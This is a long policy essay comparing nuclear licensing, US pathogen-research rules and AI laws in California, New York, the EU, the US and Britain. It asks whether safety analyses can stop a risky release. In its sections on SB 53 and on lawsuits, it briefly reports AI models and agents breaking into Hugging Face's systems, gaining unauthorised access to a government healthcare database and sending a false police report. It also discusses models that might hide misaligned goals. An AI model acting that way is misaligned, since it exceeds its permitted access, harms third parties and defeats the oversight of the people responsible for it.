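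Counting from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. But the policy gives agencies 180 days for guidance in its opening section and 120 in a later one, so an agency could argue that it has until mid-January 2027. Institutions have until then to set up their committees. The guidance will have to settle practical questions such as how a reviewer should judge a "substantial risk".

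The recombinant DNA guidelines also remain in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and sets lighter requirements for low-risk research. The draft, which was open for comment until 19 October, would apply to an institution working with an ordinary disease-causing microbe even if nobody had altered the microbe's genes.

### Scientists' objections

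The 2025 suspension showed researchers how officials might apply broad definitions. According to 虎嗅网's translated report, 40 NIH projects remain paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of those under the part of the executive order about resistance to treatment. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses.

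The American Society for Microbiology complained in July 2025 that the suspensions had stopped tuberculosis experiments which laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. Such a record is much better evidence than reviewers have for a new virus, though it does not prove that every such experiment is harmless. Those who ordered the suspensions seem to have given it little weight.

When the final policy came out, ASM (2026) objected that the line between the banned and "potential" categories was ambiguous while the penalties were high. This gives a cautious university a reason to abandon a useful experiment before anyone reviews it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. She also pointed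 out that researchers often run an experiment because they cannot predict its result.

Lipsitch has argued for stricter controls for years, so his doubts are harder to attribute to self-interest. He told Reardon that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". He and Gronvall disagree about how much of this research should happen, but both expect the policy's vague wording to deter work that carries almost no risk.

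Officials say some experiments are too dangerous whatever their benefits. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes Bhattacharya as saying "there are categories of research too risky to pursue". The policy says it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to such products against its possible harm. This gives vaccine researchers some reassurance, but it leaves unclear whether a large enough benefit can exempt an experiment from an outright ban.

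CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM's Allen Segal would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. This would help with ordinary accidents and would probably produce the data on human error that Gryphon lacked. It would do little about the publication of instructions for making a pandemic virus, or about an escape so damaging that even a very small chance of it is unacceptable. For the few experiments that carry those risks, a ban is easier to defend than a promise of better containment. The tuberculosis cases suggest that officials have not yet found a way to limit the ban to those experiments.

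### Work outside the ban

A company that takes no federal money can still do research that the government will not fund. The policy only "strongly" encourages such institutions to adopt equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous research funded by others and report it every year. The policy encourages the university to stop that research but does not clearly require it to. According to a footnote, ending all such research would take further legislation.

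The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would establish a review board by law. According to the Congressional Research Service, that board too would examine proposals for federal funding, so it would not close the gap in oversight of research funded in other ways.

The ban also mostly excludes purely computational work, even if it designs new forms of a biological agent, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. Starting the rules there is reasonable if making the organism is the difficult step, but it gives less protection if someone else can take a published design and order the DNA. Nextgov reports that scientists and technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers in June to require companies that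 sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

The Federal Select Agent Program works much more like nuclear licensing. It covers a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and possessing one without registering is unlawful, whoever funds the work. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) describes the process. A laboratory applies to the CDC or to the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, the FBI checks the people involved, and inspectors visit before work begins. The laboratory needs plans for safety, security and emergencies, and must renew its registration every three years. Inspectors can also arrive unannounced. Certain experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval.

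By 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten hazardous experiments. These figures show that the government uses its power to stop work, but they don't measure how many accidents it has avoided. Anderson-Samways and Acharya's favourable view of the programme is also based partly on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on it.

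The programme's weakness is that it covers only listed pathogens, so a laboratory that engineers a harmless or unlisted virus into a dangerous one may never have needed to register. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that proposals to base the programme on risk have not been adopted, and that experts disagree about how dangerous an organism would be if nobody has made it yet. American rules are therefore strictest about possessing pathogens already known to be dangerous, while control over new ones depends largely on who funds the work.

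Canada requires a licence for potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on newly engineered organisms, and applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. It also applies stricter rules to a list of known dangers. Laboratories therefore have clear rules for familiar pathogens, and reviewers also assess work on novel ones, even when it is privately funded. They still have to judge organisms that do not exist yet, with no better data than Gryphon had.

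## What stands between a safety analysis and the release of an AI model?

When a safety analysis turns out badly, the company that wrote it usually decides whether to release the model anyway. No American law requires the largest AI companies to get permission before releasing a model. These companies also pay for their own work, whereas biologists usually need public money for dangerous research, which the government can refuse to provide.

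The industry once seemed open to stricter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models. Since then, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate such models.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. Anthropic's has changed the most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the protections each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide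 measures on its own.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, none will pause. Nuclear regulators reject the equivalent argument, so a utility cannot get a licence by showing that its competitors' reactors are just as dangerous.

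Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might. He accepted that people had still taken the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied under the LessWrong copy of the post that employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment. Both accounts can be true, and they suggest that outsiders should put little weight on a company's promise if the company can rewrite it.

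Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can clearly make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
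| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

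The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have such models and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision on a risk assessment and any release that depends on it. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. This requirement is useful because that argument is the one most open to abuse. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

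Otherwise, Anthropic has to get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers may publish their criticism, but they cannot block a release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days and does not yet promise to wait for their comments before its board reviews the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of what the decision-makers read. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that a developer did not intend, resembles a safety case. Anthropic claims that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It supports this with four weaker claims, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training,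 a study of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.

Together these make a strong case only if they are fairly independent, but a model that hid its goals well might defeat several at once. The conclusion matters because Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the model is misaligned in this way.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but it must announce the change and keep its own protections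 stricter than the competitor's.

OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The finding led to extra safeguards, and OpenAI also judged whether those were enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before a wide release. The revision strengthened the policy by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers covered and extending the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. But Google had said earlier that year that its adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. By early 2026, all three companies had made some of their promises depend on what their competitors did.

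### A release that Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

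Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay also came at a good stage, because a company that delays training avoids creating a dangerous model before it is ready to contain it. A check just before release would come after months of internal use.

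It is less clear whether a particular analysis caused the delay. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report from earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but does not connect this to the delay. Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example of an analysis changing a release, because Anthropic withheld it from the public because of its capabilities. In both cases Anthropic chose to hold back, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to under the policy.

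Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay, but a single morning's price is a poor guide to how they would react to a year without a new model.

Amodei would like the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. His company, Anthropic, is trying a 14-day wait. That might be long enough to find an obvious fault, but two researchers needed three weeks just to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

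### California's law: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

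These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of the model's catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and may not punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

None of this requires a company to get approval. Releasing a model above a certain level of risk could be unlawful if the company's published framework rules it out, but could be lawful if the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. A company therefore reduces its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic's policy says that the company deals with the specific terms of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its best-known promises may not be the easiest for California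 to enforce.

Critics say that OpenAI's release of Astra shows the law's limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and released its Astra models without them. OpenAI did publish a long system card about its tests. If the group is right, California could fine OpenAI, but the law did not prevent it from releasing the models without the promised assessments.

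The law can also miss harm that happens before release. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. One likely reason is that the law requires reporting a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An incident that hurts nobody can still be the best available warning of a worse one, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was before the Three Mile Island accident.

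*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should put the law into practice and defends the law's basic approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. A law that mainly produces evidence is a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, since lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

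The checking is the less developed part. Singer and colleagues say that California needs stronger means of evaluating models and better information about serious incidents, and that it has not yet dealt with AI that fully automates AI research. California also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. Until then, a company can satisfy much of the law with a vague document. The contributors know the subject well, but some have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

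Support for compulsory checks is growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what an evaluator does. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns against copying California's SB 53 into federal law unchanged. California's legislature can amend the law in a year or two, but Congress can take many years to update a statute, so a federal version would need an agency with the power to change which models and incidents it covers.

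### The release ban that two states dropped

Lawmakers in California and New York had both passed stronger bills. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required a way to shut the model down completely. FPF's *California’s SB 53* notes that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill's successor lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

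New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that removed the ban and brought the Act closer to California's law. The final law takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office to oversee the companies.

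A ban of this kind is weaker than a licence, because nobody checks the developer's judgement before release. But it would have made the release unlawful if that judgement was unreasonable, whatever the developer's framework said. An internal analysis that found a serious danger would then have been evidence against the company in court. This might have persuaded executives to delay the release, but it might also have discouraged some from commissioning the analysis.

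Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later.

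Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it judges that the model meets that standard. It must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

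The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the company again decides whether to release the model. But the European Commission can demand more information, evaluate the model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. This resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut down a running plant, except that the company does not first need the equivalent of an operating licence. The power could work well for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but it would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

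| Law | Approval before release | What the authorities can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | None | Restrict or withdraw the model, or fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

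For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a Californian fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, while a European fine of 3 per cent is $1.5 billion. The Californian fine may still hurt the company's reputation, but on cost alone only the European one is likely to affect the timing of a major release.

### Federal review in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a federal review of AI models' hacking abilities. As the Federation of American Scientists describes the process, national security agencies develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they give it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

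The US government invites companies to take part in its review of AI models but does not require them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A White House official announced in August that the testing framework was complete. The review covers only cybersecurity, so a model could pass without anyone in government examining whether it helps people make biological weapons.

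The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are no public criteria for trusted partners either. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers. But a developer that cannot see the standard does not know what it has to prove, and the public cannot tell whether the government applies it fairly.

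The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that these events amount to licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any such requirement. Hess (2026) had already asked in July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, whether the framework was truly voluntary.

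Lawfare's description is right about the government's power, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat a request as an order. But this arrangement lacks most of what makes nuclear licensing useful for acting on safety analysis. A reactor company knows which questions it must answer, and the regulator publishes its evaluation and has to explain a refusal. Export law is meant to control what foreigners can obtain, so officials can use it to stop a model without finding it unsafe, and can leave a dangerous model alone if it raises no concern about foreign access. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information, a technology news site.

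The White House has also obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

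Outside auditors could help, because at present a company's executives may be the only people who know that it has ignored its own analysis. But companies have to hire the auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so the first auditors may begin without an agreed test to apply. The accord is also voluntary, and an auditor who finds a problem has no legal power to hold back a model. An independent adviser approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports, so the value of an audit also depends heavily on who chooses the auditors and who sees their findings.

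The administration has been firmer about incidents. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The requirement gives officials more information after something goes wrong, but no new reason to refuse a release.

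### Britain tests models but cannot stop them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more technical expertise than most regulators but no power to regulate. It tests models before release only when developers let it. It could not insist on testing Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, or on finishing its work on GPT-6 Astra.

AISI's access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times, citing the Daily Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed this by 11 October. Still, the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's work with a request.

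A committee of MPs examined these weaknesses in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which AI risks society accepts, and it identified ten gaps:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
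4. too little control over training, containment and use inside companies
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The second, fifth and seventh gaps matter most for turning an analysis into a decision. A regulator without the power to halt a deployment could only publish a warning, even if it had access, and one without access would have to rely on the company's account when deciding whether to use that power. California's law deals mainly with the sixth and tenth gaps. The EU has gone further, particularly on the second and seventh, but it too lets companies release a model before officials have reached a conclusion.

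The committee also wants a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with rights for users, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, relied on that difficulty when he rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview in early December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued Britain could lose access to foreign technology, including the AI it needs to defend itself, if it legislated alone. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for independent researchers to examine models before their commercial release, as happens with aircraft and medicines. The interview, which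 was not a formal reply to the committee, shows that ministers would rather negotiate common standards during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, while keeping the option of acting sooner.

Reynolds has a reasonable point, because a developer could skip a fairly small market if its rules were slow or unpredictable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's Code, but that is only weak evidence that they would accept British testing, since the European market is much larger and the Code does not require approval. A short test with a firm deadline would give companies less reason to stay away, if AISI could do the work in time. Metreweli put AISI's funding at £80 million a year and world spending on AI at more than £2 trillion.

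## What makes a safety analysis binding, and at what cost?

A safety analysis is binding if a bad result stops the project, or at least makes it unlawful to continue. American rules for nuclear power and federally funded biology can have this effect. The main AI laws mostly leave the decision with the developer:

| | US nuclear power | US federally funded biology | AI in California and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
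| What triggers review | Building or running a power reactor | A proposal that might have a listed dangerous outcome | Computing used in training, above 10²⁶ calculations in California or 10²⁵ in the EU |
| How early it applies | Before construction, and again before loading fuel | Before the agency pays | Mostly around the time of release |
| Who writes the analysis | The company | The researcher and a committee at the institution | The developer |
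| Who reviews it | NRC staff and an outside advisory committee | A government-wide body | The developer, though officials may check later |
| What standard applies | Published federal rules | No "substantial risk" of a listed outcome that could seriously harm society | Largely the developer's own framework |
| What happens if reviewers are late | The company waits | The researcher waits | The developer can release the model |
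| Who can stop the project | The NRC | The funding agency | The developer, and in the EU also the European Commission after release |
| Who falls outside | Some military and Department of Energy reactors | Most privately funded and purely computational work | Developers of models below the thresholds |

The rule for what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline can decide whether a product is sold, as it nearly did with thalidomide. In 1960 an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. That September a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor and kept restarting the 60-day period by ruling the application incomplete. Meanwhile, doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children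 worldwide but relatively few in the United States. A less stubborn reviewer might have allowed the drug to be sold just by running out of time. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that companies had to wait for approval.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before Britain's AI Security Institute had finished its experiments, and the institute had no review period it could restart. But making applicants wait can also hold up research. Some tuberculosis projects that NIH paused in 2025 are still waiting, partly because the new review process is not ready. A regulator that can block a project by doing nothing should have a deadline. If it misses the deadline, it could have to explain why to a court, but the applicant would not automatically get permission.

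Reviewers also need a standard that the applicant did not write. Touzet and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare an AI developer's audited risk estimates with a limit set in advance. They leave the limit to policymakers, and so far no government has set one. Without a standard, even an independent and punctual reviewer has no clear grounds for refusing approval. The standard could consist of fixed requirements for equipment and design rather than a probability, as in much of nuclear licensing.

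### One project under three sets of rules

Suppose a team at an American university trains an AI model on the genetic sequences of viruses. The team wants to redesign the shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapy into cells, so that the virus reaches the heart more easily. The team will then make the best designs in a laboratory. Training takes 10²⁴ calculations.

No AI law would require permission at any stage, so the team could put the weights online on the day training ended. The training run's compute is a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's, and the voluntary federal review covers only hacking.

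Under the July 2026 biology policy, the first check depends on how the team applies for money. Changing which tissues a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes the policy lists. But a carrier that cannot reproduce is very unlikely to cause serious harm to society, so the team could probably declare that its experiment falls outside the policy's definitions. If it seeks federal money for the whole project, it has to make this declaration before training begins. If it first seeks money for the computing alone, it may not have to make the declaration until it applies for laboratory money, when the model could already have been public for a year. If a private donor pays for the laboratory, the team may never have to make it. The team would still have to follow NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines if the university takes NIH money.

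A system based on reactor licensing would require permission before training, just as a reactor needs permission before construction, and again before anyone used the model. The review before training would be the earliest of the checks, but it would also be based on the least information, because nobody can say in detail what a model will design before the model exists. It could also cost a small team more than the research itself.

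The planned experiment is fairly safe, but the model is more worrying because a stranger could download it and use it to redesign a dangerous virus. Neither the AI laws nor the biology policy clearly requires anyone to check for that. Hold points like those in British nuclear regulation would suit this project better than a single licence. The team could train and test the model freely, but would need permission to release the weights or to make any design that might spread between people. The reviewers would have to include people who can test AI models and people who understand viruses.

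### How far do the comparisons hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Three of its four categories cover the early control of new technologies, international security, and international agreements, and only the fourth covers domestic safety regulation. Many objections to the nuclear comparison are therefore about comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and may not apply to comparing it to nuclear power stations.

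In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities. One difference is that governments can usually notice someone moving reactors or centrifuges across a border, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them and cheaply remove the safeguards with further training. This is a good objection to relying on recalls, and it strengthens the case for checking models before release.

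Open releases limit what such a check can achieve. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that people could already download many models just one generation behind the best. Keeping a dangerous model off the market would protect the public only until an open model caught up, unless regulators also covered open releases, including foreign ones.

AI also has far more users than nuclear power has operators, and no regulator could license every user. It could still license the few companies that train the largest models, which need large numbers of scarce chips. Licensing only those companies would miss small, specialised models like the university team's. Klyman and Piliero also point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Private ownership matters less for licensing, because private companies own most American power reactors too.

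Slow rulemaking is a more serious problem. Congress asked for new reactor rules in 2019, and the resulting rules, Part 53, took effect in 2026. A detailed test for AI models written in 2019 would have been obsolete long before 2026. Lawmakers would do better to set in law who decides and what happens by default, and let a regulator update the tests.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show what is unlikely to work. But the review notes that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun with different rules. The lessons about institutions seem to transfer best. Separating the regulator from the promoter makes sense for any dangerous technology, but a rule that a cooling system must keep working when one part breaks has no obvious equivalent inside a neural network.

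Klyman and Piliero would borrow from biology policy instead, and have companies assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before deployment. Biology is closer to AI in that its hazards can be copied, since a virus reproduces and nobody can recall published instructions for making one. But American biology policy gets most of its force from public funding, which the largest AI companies do not need.

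### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to act on its own safety analysis, even if no regulator reads it. This incentive weakens when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million. If the company and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion, their expected loss is only $5 million. They would expect to save money by rejecting a $20 million safeguard that removed the danger, even though it would prevent $100 million of expected damage.

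In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per nuclear plant. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, committed the government to another $500 million and capped liability at the total of $560 million. That was 8 per cent of the $7 billion of damage that Brookhaven estimated the same year. The cap helped the industry to start, but it left the public to bear most of the cost of the worst accidents.

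Today each American nuclear power site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's power reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how safely the others operate. A similar pool might help with AI, where Anthropic argues that a careful company can do little if its competitors are careless. But there are only a few leading developers, so the pool would be small unless each contributed billions.

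Insurers can also influence a project before any accident, by refusing to cover it or demanding precautions. But they have little basis for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. According to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig), the warning was that there might be no single insurer with the capacity. Liability and insurance are therefore least useful for the catastrophes that most need analysis beforehand. They are most useful for harms that are common enough to price, that victims can trace to a company, and that the company can afford.

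### Asking a court to stop the project

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider tried to stop it in court in 2008. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how they failed in three courts, none of which ruled on whether the collider was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, a federal judge acknowledged that the scientific debate mattered to more than just physicists, but found the American role in the collider too small for US environmental law to apply.

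Judges can stop an activity merely because it is risky, but they seldom do, since nobody has been hurt yet and safety regulations usually cover the danger. In a case that a US appeals court heard in 1946, a railway feared that a Kentucky coal company's removal of coal pillars from its mine would cause landslides onto the railway's track. Experts were evenly split on whether the danger was real. The lower court had allowed the mining because a deadly landslide would take an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds" and reversed the decision.

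Taken literally, that principle would forbid railways as well as mines, so judges need some way to decide which small risks are worth stopping. Johnson thinks a judge could ask who employs the people who wrote the safety analysis, what their colleagues expect of them, and whether their argument is complex enough to hide convenient assumptions. CERN's chief scientific officer said officials were told to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small. This gives a judge good reason to distrust the officials' assurances, but little evidence about whether black holes are a danger.

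Courts now face similar questions about AI. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's ban on unfair business practices. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also lists incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

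The nonprofits have a stronger case than the collider's critics, because they can point to harm that has already occurred and no treaty protects the companies. But these incidents are much smaller than the catastrophe the nonprofits fear, so a judge might accept all of them as proven and still order better containment instead of a halt. The nonprofits must also persuade the court that developing these models is unfair, which is harder than showing that a company broke a specific safety rule. Johnson makes this point by imagining a world regulator of particle accelerators. If the regulator had issued binding standards and the collider had violated one, getting a court to stop the machine would have been easy. Lawsuits are therefore more useful for enforcing an existing safety standard than for making up for the lack of one.

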